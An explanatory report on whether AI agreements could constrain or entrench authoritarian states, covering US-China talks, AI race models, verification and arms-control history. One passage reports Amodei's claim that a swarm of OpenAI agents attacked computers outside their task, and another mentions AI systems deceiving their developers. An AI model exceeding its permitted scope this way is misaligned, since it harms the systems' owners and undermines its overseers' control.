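# AI agreements with authoritarian states: whether they can constrain, and whether they could entrench

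## The question, the kinds of agreement and the positions

Governments and researchers disagree about whether an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could constrain an authoritarian state, and about whether signing one would strengthen that state's rulers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Neither government has accepted a limit on AI that the other can check. Some analysts oppose such limits because they expect an authoritarian government to cheat, or to gain standing from taking part. Others think that leaving such governments out makes a dangerous race more likely.

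### Basic terms

An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Political scientists usually sort autocracies by who holds power. A party holds it in a one-party state such as China, officers hold it in a military regime, and a ruling family holds it in a monarchy such as those of the Gulf. In a personalist regime, one leader has removed the party's and the army's power to check him. These differences matter for agreements because a ruler who answers to a party or an officer corps may find it harder to break a promise than one who answers to nobody. Many autocracies are also closed, meaning that journalists, courts and opposition parties cannot freely expose what the government hides, so foreigners learn less about whether it keeps its word.

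"Agreement" here means any undertaking between governments, from a hotline to a treaty with inspectors. An agreement constrains a state if the state does less of something than it would have done without the agreement. This is a stricter test than compliance, which only requires behaviour to match the text. For example, a government whose generals never wanted to let software launch a missile can promise never to allow it, and comply fully without being constrained.

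Entrenching a government means making it harder to remove, or making its hold on advanced AI harder to undo. One route is legitimation, in which the government gains standing at home or abroad when other states accept it as a partner. The extreme case is lock-in, where one group's rule becomes very hard to reverse.

Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time. Developers make them by training, a long computation in which a program adjusts itself to huge amounts of data. The computing power this requires is called compute, and engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's estimate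 that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Compute depends on buildings full of specialised chips, so it is easier to count or withhold than an idea or a piece of code. Most proposals for verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping its word, therefore start with the chips.

### What an agreement might constrain

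An agreement could cover frontier development, which is the training of ever more capable systems, and the dangers those systems bring, such as help in making biological weapons or behaviour the developer cannot control. It could cover military use, including targeting, intelligence analysis and the command of weapons. Or it could cover a government's use of AI to watch and sort its own people and censor what they read.

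Success with one of these can leave the other two unchanged. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and he urged American laboratories to keep their lead. Both armies could honour it while both countries trained larger models every year and Chinese police ran whatever cameras they liked. A cap on training would hold back the next generation of models but leave soldiers and censors with those already built, and face recognition does not need a frontier model.

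Some proposals deliberately leave out domestic use. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urged Britain to work with China on the gravest risks of advanced systems. He noted that Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", but he did not count this among the subjects on which talks would be useful. The cooperation he recommends could succeed completely without giving Chinese citizens any more freedom of speech.

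For other people that omission is the main problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him, and has described China's government as autocratic and as operating a high-tech surveillance state (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Someone who mostly fears runaway AI could call a deal a success while someone who mostly fears police states calls it a failure, even if they agree on every fact about it. The worry about entrenchment applies most directly to domestic use, but a government that gains chips or prestige from a deal about something else may also strengthen its position at home.

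### Six kinds of agreement, from a hotline to a halt

Diplomats and researchers have discussed agreements that differ greatly in how much restraint and disclosure they require. A hotline is the least demanding because it limits nothing, but it still takes preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system and a market crash could all qualify. A closed state would be uncomfortable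 admitting an accident to a rival, perhaps before its own public has heard of it, and American companies and officials would dislike making such admissions too.

Agreements on shared principles require fewer procedures and promise more, but a closed state can sign one without disclosing anything. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States, China, Britain and others called for a global approach to AI's risks. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is also an agreement on principles, and its weakness is vagueness. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether a commander could satisfy it by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. It adds that the Chinese foreign ministry, in its account, mentioned human control over AI without naming any limit on military systems. Neither government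 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

An exchange of testing practices involves more technical detail. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two countries to share methods for evaluating advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side would have to describe how it looks for dangerous abilities, and the other might work out from this which ones it has found. Singer warned that technical exchanges on safety could also inadvertently improve China's systems.

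Conditions on chip sales are the first kind of agreement with a material stake. The seller's government allows the export of advanced chips only if the buyer accepts terms, such as limits on who may use them and where. A closed state would then have to give foreigners a say in how its data centres are run. The United States has so far mostly acted alone toward China instead of bargaining. It licenses nothing more advanced than Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and in November it tightened the rules on renting computing power abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials also kept chip controls out of the incident-alert proposal they made to China in September. According to Bessent, Chinese firms have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips. If he is right, the United States has less leverage than it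 appears to, because buyers who don't need the chips can refuse the terms.

Verified limits would combine a rule, such as a ceiling on the FLOP in a training run, with a way for the other side to check it. A closed state would have to let foreigners or their instruments into its data centres and give some assurance that it had no others. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that monitors would probably need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, and that governments are very unlikely to grant it. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage but that AI has nothing equivalent to measure. Engineers have studied whether that is true of compute. Politics is a separate obstacle. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that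 an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The most demanding proposal is a halt, in which every state would stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue of that name is not about a halt.) A halt would require everything that verified limits require, and governments would also have to forgo what many of them regard as the most valuable achievement in the field. The danger of breakout would also be greatest under a halt, because a party that secretly prepared and then quit might gain a decisive advantage before the others could respond.

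### The main positions

McBride and Thierer belong to the camp that wants no binding deal and a continued American lead. They write that global safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", and they expect rivals to use any American restraint to catch up. Anthropic also holds that democracies must lead, and according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei frames cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. But he has called for slower frontier development, so he only partly fits McBride and Thierer's camp.

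The R Street Institute advises holding talks but signing nothing binding. It welcomes crisis channels and voluntary norms, but warns that friendly talks can gradually lead to limits that only the honest party keeps. Its position is close to that of McBride and Thierer, who also call dialogue wise. Thierer works at R Street.

Others would include rivals because excluding them encourages a race. In *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of Amodei invokes the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. Race risk is the added danger when rivals cut safety or speed up for fear of falling behind. Singer also wants China included, but because the two sides already share some interests, since no government wants terrorists to easily build a bioweapon or a powerful AI system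 to deceive its developers.

Support for verified limits has come mostly from scientists. Singer describes statements by leading researchers from China and the West, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The researchers asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies, stop the development of models that show certain levels of risk, and fund research into verification. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once proposed an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

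Governments do not fit neatly into any of these camps. At the Shenzhen meetings, Trump opposed global regulation that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that a White House official had already said the United States would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new oversight bodies. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but the state media wording of his call in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) includes no offer of inspection.

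Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further. He hopes for a common framework of rules among G20 members during the British presidency in 2027, according to Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul*. His government speaks of what The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) calls a regulatory "coalition of the willing". One of his four principles is independent checking of how developers manage risk, which would not by itself let one state inspect another.

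### China, the other cases and the evidence

Nearly all of the argument above is about China because it is the only authoritarian state near the frontier. The Gulf monarchies are another case. They have little frontier research of their own but want American chips and large data centres, so an agreement with them is more about terms of sale than mutual restraint. Smaller states can also choose which power's initiatives to join. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

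No government has yet tried a verified limit on AI, so the evidence on whether such agreements would constrain or entrench autocracies is indirect. Formal models of races and monitoring show what follows if rivals have certain aims and information, but they cannot establish that Chinese or American leaders have those aims. Causal arguments describe how a deal might strengthen a regime, for instance through prestige or technology, but they don't show how often this happens or how large the effect is.

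Statistical studies can draw on many treaties and regimes, but governments choose what to sign, and those that sign may have meant to behave that way anyway. Historical cases, especially nuclear ones, come with records of inspection, cheating and collapse, though warheads differ from computer programs in ways that affect verification. Engineers can test whether a device would detect a forbidden training run, but not whether the Chinese Communist Party would let anyone install it. The AI agreements made so far involve the right technology and some of the right governments, but those with China have required so little that compliance is weak evidence of how its government would treat a burdensome limit.

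## Models of an AI race: what leaving a rival out does to risk

Economists and philosophers have formally modelled the argument that excluding a rival encourages a race. The modeller gives each competitor some choices and a value for each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would want to change its own choice if the others kept theirs.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

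Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

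A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

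Knowledge changes the result. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks because the strong ones can win without them. When all capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety just far enough that the runner-up has no reason to compete, so a narrow lead is dangerous. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
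|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages are high because cutting corners matters as much as capability when μ = 1. If μ is 2, two bitter rivals face risks of 0%, 33% and 42%. Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. More enmity always raises the risk. More teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

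The model does not include agreements. Armstrong and colleagues only suggest that trust, shared discoveries and joint projects would lower enmity or the number of teams, and that coordination might let the teams leave the equilibrium. Leaving a rival out therefore raises the risk only if it increases enmity or keeps more teams racing separately. A coalition of democracies could lower the risk without China. If it merged four of five bitterly opposed teams into one, leaving two, the risk in the first column would fall from 80% to 50%. The gain would be smaller if the rival had been only half as hostile before the coalition formed.

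The "teams" can also be companies inside one country, so an agreement with China would not by itself end the race between American companies. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, writes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She also reports that OpenAI later paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, so a company will sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly.

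*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that giving every team a value of 0 in a disaster assumes that the disaster hits all of them equally. This assumption matters especially for governments, because a government that expected its rival to suffer most would have less reason to be careful.

### Later models of information, laggards and pauses

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that information is dangerous. It models states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. In the model, a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance gives a large advantage in the chance of winning. When states reveal their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they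 are close have more reason to cut back on safety. Exchanging information with a closed rival could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on what the two sides learn.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state will not deploy unsafe technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the trailing state is capable and the rivalry is bitter, it may deploy even while behind. The risk depends on hostility and capability together, so a policy that weakens a rival while angering it could raise or lower the risk.

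Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the argument about exclusion most directly in *Against racing to AGI*. They write that supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They reply that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. If that is right, a government that leaves its rival out has to count the rival's reaction against the policy. The argument is about incentives, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the particular numbers in their pay-off tables.

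The most detailed recent model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), concerns a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the researchers chose after reviewing surveys of AI experts. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity. A catastrophe is worth −C, which can be far worse than losing to the rival. The model also includes σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. The larger σ is, the less a lead or a burst of speed guarantees victory.

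Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. The formulas then give two thresholds for C, about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each does what it expects the other to do. An agreement can constrain them only in this middle range, because below it neither would keep a promise to pause and above it both would pause without one. If losing is less terrible (W = 0.7), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

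That result supports inclusion, but it depends on how the researchers define a pause. In their model, two states that pause still compete, and one still wins, completely safely. A pause is in effect a slower race without danger, which makes it more attractive than a halt with no end date. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

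*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a large prize for the winner leads players to deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win safely and so prevent the disaster. If pausing only let an equally careless rival go first, the disaster would be just as likely, and its size would not affect the decision. A government's willingness to hold back therefore depends partly on whether it believes that doing so would make a disaster less likely.

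### A worked comparison of racing and agreeing

A calculation with the values of Armstrong and colleagues shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose, for illustration, that a state that races faces a 20% chance of disaster, and has a 70% chance of winning if there is no disaster. An agreement lowers the chance of disaster to 5%, but also lowers the state's chance of winning to 50%.

The value of racing is 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − e)), or 0.8(1 − 0.3e), and the value of the agreement is 0.95(1 − 0.5e). The agreement is worth more than racing as long as e is below about 0.64. A state that rates the rival's success only a little below its own, with e at 0.2, gets 0.86 from the agreement and 0.75 from racing. A state with e at 0.9 gets 0.52 from the agreement and 0.58 from racing.

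Changing one number at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | The agreement is better if e is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.64 |
| The agreement lowers the risk of disaster only to 10% | 0.48 |
| The agreement lowers the risk of disaster only to 15% | 0.27 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk of disaster | 0.94 |
| The rival cheats, and the state's chance of winning under the agreement falls to 40% | 0.45 |

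If racing carries a risk above about 32%, the agreement is better even for someone who thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the agreement barely lowers the risk, only someone who is nearly indifferent about who wins should want it. So two people who distrust the Chinese Communist Party can disagree about the agreement because one thinks racing is much more dangerous than the other does.

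Enmity in this example includes everything a person fears from a rival's control of advanced AI, such as foreign domination, repression or lock-in. Some people may think permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction, which would put e above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but don't model it. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than a rival's victory, but not the reverse. Neither model can therefore represent the view that an authoritarian victory would be worse than a catastrophe.

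In the original example, the rival has only a 30% chance of winning a race. An agreement raises this to 50% and makes disaster less likely, so the rival does better under the agreement at every level of enmity. That gives a lagging autocracy a good reason to sign, but it might do even better by signing and then cheating, so the other side's ability to detect cheating also matters.

### Taking the lead and then bargaining

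Some people would accept an eventual bargain but want democracies to get well ahead first. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called this an "entente" strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Even its worst adversaries might eventually stop competing when faced with a stronger military and an attractive offer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead for similar reasons, so that it has more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

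The race models give this strategy some support, because a wide lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but it also makes the laggard less willing. If the leader in the earlier case from Roussel and colleagues (W = 1, σ = 0.1) has an 88% chance of winning when both sides take the same precautions, the laggard answers a pause with a pause only if C is above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two sides are equal. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

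In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), Aditya Sinha uses this model to criticise Amodei. He argues that a laggard stops racing when it comes to fear catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply will not increase that fear. He is right about the laggard's motives in the model, but a longer lead still makes the laggard's racing less dangerous. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard wins about 38% of the time in the case above, but only about 4% of the time if the leader's advantage is raised to 99%. The entente could therefore reduce the danger without persuading the rival to agree, as long as the leader uses its advantage to be careful.

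In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that competitors can sometimes reduce the risk this way without anyone to enforce the pact. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large, because a laggard close behind has a lot to give up and one far behind has little to offer the leader. Trying for the largest possible lead could therefore make the gap too wide for a deal to work.

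Other critics doubt that the rival would wait. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing. He wants to withhold chips from China without treating it as an enemy to defeat.

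Amodei now places more emphasis on cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers outside their task. He proposed putting outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though the steps need not strictly follow that order. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". Sinha counts four levels of cooperation in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

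But Amodei has kept the first half of the entente. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his hope that these measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI is both infeasible and undesirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The practical change since 2024 is that he wants talks with China while the democracies build their lead, rather than after they have won it.

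Chinese commentators see a contradiction in this. Technology analyst Xiang Ligang told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The foreign ministry said that confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. These statements also serve China's interest in buying chips, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would refuse a deal while the controls remain. Beijing accepted September's dialogue and incident channel with the controls in place, though both required little of it.

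### Whether export controls slow a rival or spur it

The entente depends on export controls holding a rival back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the best estimates. Epoch, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past trends, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation closes about six and a half months of that gap, though there is little evidence for that figure.

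These numbers suggest that a shortage of compute slows Chinese laboratories, but they don't show how much of the shortage comes from the controls. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which puts the American advantage in compute at ten times, also points to the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies spend on data centres, so part of the gap would exist even if China could buy any chip it wanted. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are held back by a shortage of compute, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so its view deserves some caution.

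The opposite argument is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient and pushes China to build its own chips. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose model came close to the best American ones in early 2025. Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that he thought this made the controls more important, because one Chinese company had now joined the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier. ChinaTalk doubts that scarcity gives Chinese laboratories an advantage in software. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason for laboratories with less compute to innovate faster, since those with more can run more experiments.

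The argument has somewhat better support in hardware, if Bessent is right that Chinese demand for H200s is weak. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production within about ten years and to stay only one or two years behind in models until then. But nobody can observe how hard China would have worked on its own chips without the controls. The evidence is consistent with the controls slowing Chinese models now and possibly speeding up Chinese chipmaking later. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how soon the most dangerous systems arrive.

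ChinaTalk's main conclusion also weakens the claim that leaving China out forces a race. If Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by following American ones, an American slowdown would give them less to follow. The author expects limits on compute to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and thinks holding finished models back longer might preserve it. The United States could then slow down somewhat without an agreement. This would work only while China remained a follower, and a limit strict enough to use up the lead would again require China's cooperation.

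### Pay-offs that the two sides dispute

The models show what follows from a set of assumed values, but the dispute is largely about which values to assume. Sinha quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". That view puts W at its maximum in Roussel and colleagues' model, where an agreement is hardest to sustain. Bauschard doubts that a lead in AI models would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. His view implies a much lower W. The model cannot determine which of them is right. Most of the models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American party facing an election may choose differently from a country planning for the long term.

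Leaders' beliefs about catastrophe are just as uncertain. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, the Bletchley Declaration, new safety institutes and polls, including one in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. Polls and letters do not measure what heads of government believe. KPBS reports that Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The cited polls did not include China's public, and none of the researchers' evidence shows how China's leaders would weigh a catastrophe against an American victory.

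## Models of monitoring: when rivals can hold each other to a limit

Whether a rival secretly breaks an agreement depends on how much it could gain, how much it would lose if caught, and how likely the other side is to catch it in time.

### The chance of detection that makes cheating unprofitable

Suppose a state gains A if it cheats undetected and loses L if the other side detects the cheating early enough to respond. L includes any penalty and the benefits lost when the agreement collapses. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)A − pL on average, compared with 0 for keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore brings no average gain once p reaches A/(A + L).

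| Gain from undetected cheating, compared with the loss from timely detection | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times as large | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

Inspections can be repeated, so no single one has to be this good. If each monthly inspection independently has a 20% chance of finding a secret project, twelve inspections have a 93% chance of finding it. That would deter a year-long project even if A were nine times L. But a three-month project would be inspected only three times, and the 49% chance of discovery is slightly too low to deter it even if A equals L.

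When leaders think a technology is decisive, A is very large, which raises the threshold. Monitors also have less time, because finding a secret project is no use once the cheater has gained the upper hand. A leader who agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins should therefore want almost perfect monitoring of a rival. A leader who thinks a hurried secret project might well end in catastrophe should expect the rival to be less tempted to cheat, provided the rival thinks so too.

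### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain arms races, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But a team that checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base, so states are reluctant to admit enough inspectors to reach the threshold.

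In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. The monitor can tolerate the arming, respond with something costly (sanctions, an arms build-up or war), or offer better terms in return for restraint. In each period the first state can secretly spend k on arming, with a chance λ of success. Success becomes obvious to everyone. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability τ. An agreement without inspections can hold if

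δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two rivals together save by avoiding the arms race or war, and G is how much better off the cheater would be if it armed successfully than if the monitor caught and punished it. The discount factor δ is below 1, so later gains count for less. The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, because the monitor cannot offer a reward larger than S and can withdraw it only after discovering the cheating.

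For illustration, let S be 1, G be 5, k be 0.1 and δ be almost 1. If λ is 0.1, the monitor needs a detection rate of about 33%. If λ is 0.2, so that the cheater can arm about twice as fast, the monitor needs 88%. Doubling G instead has almost the same effect. Coe and Vaynman assume no false alarms, but note that frequent ones would make an agreement harder to sustain, because the monitor might punish an honest state.

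When a monitor's own spies and satellites don't detect enough cheating, inspections can raise the detection rate. They must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If, for example, deterrence requires 80% detection and anything above 60% exposes the inspected state to attack, no deal exists, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race. The monitor cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

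Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however large the advantage from cheating. The inspected state could allow perfect monitoring at no risk, and the monitor would see any cheating at once and respond as it would have without an agreement. The simple formula fits this, since A/(A + L) is always below 100% if L is above zero. An agreement on a decisive technology is therefore possible, but it requires more openness, which a state is less likely to consider safe. The result also depends on immediate detection. If a government stopped training large models and found out six months later that its rival had continued, it would have lost those six months.

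### What happened in Iraq, between the wars and in the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and they needed access to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. In captured recordings of his meetings, officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

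Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motives, but this conclusion is less secure. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely. Coe and Vaynman also cite searches to show that thorough inspection was practical, but these took place after the invasion had removed Saddam's government.

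Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so each navy could monitor its rivals through spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and air forces required inspections, because any country with conscription could expand its army fast and civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

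Some Cold War agreements became possible when the trade-off eased. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 and a similar agreement succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The two sides later settled for narrower checks, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

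These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly matters in major cases. But Coe and Vaynman selected three settings instead of testing every negotiation, and they rely largely on officials' statements to judge how severe the trade-off was. As the Soviet generals showed, people with other reasons to resist an agreement can claim that inspections would endanger security.

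### Dual-use technology and the position of AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this trade-off worse. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, but the overlap varies. They rate how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, judging by the technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. The harder the uses are to distinguish, the more closely a monitor has to look. They also rate integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

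They rated 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, and compared the ratings with the history of attempts to control each one.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, as with warships, where states relied on their own intelligence |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Modest prospects, as with nuclear technology, where states accepted intrusive inspections | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970 |

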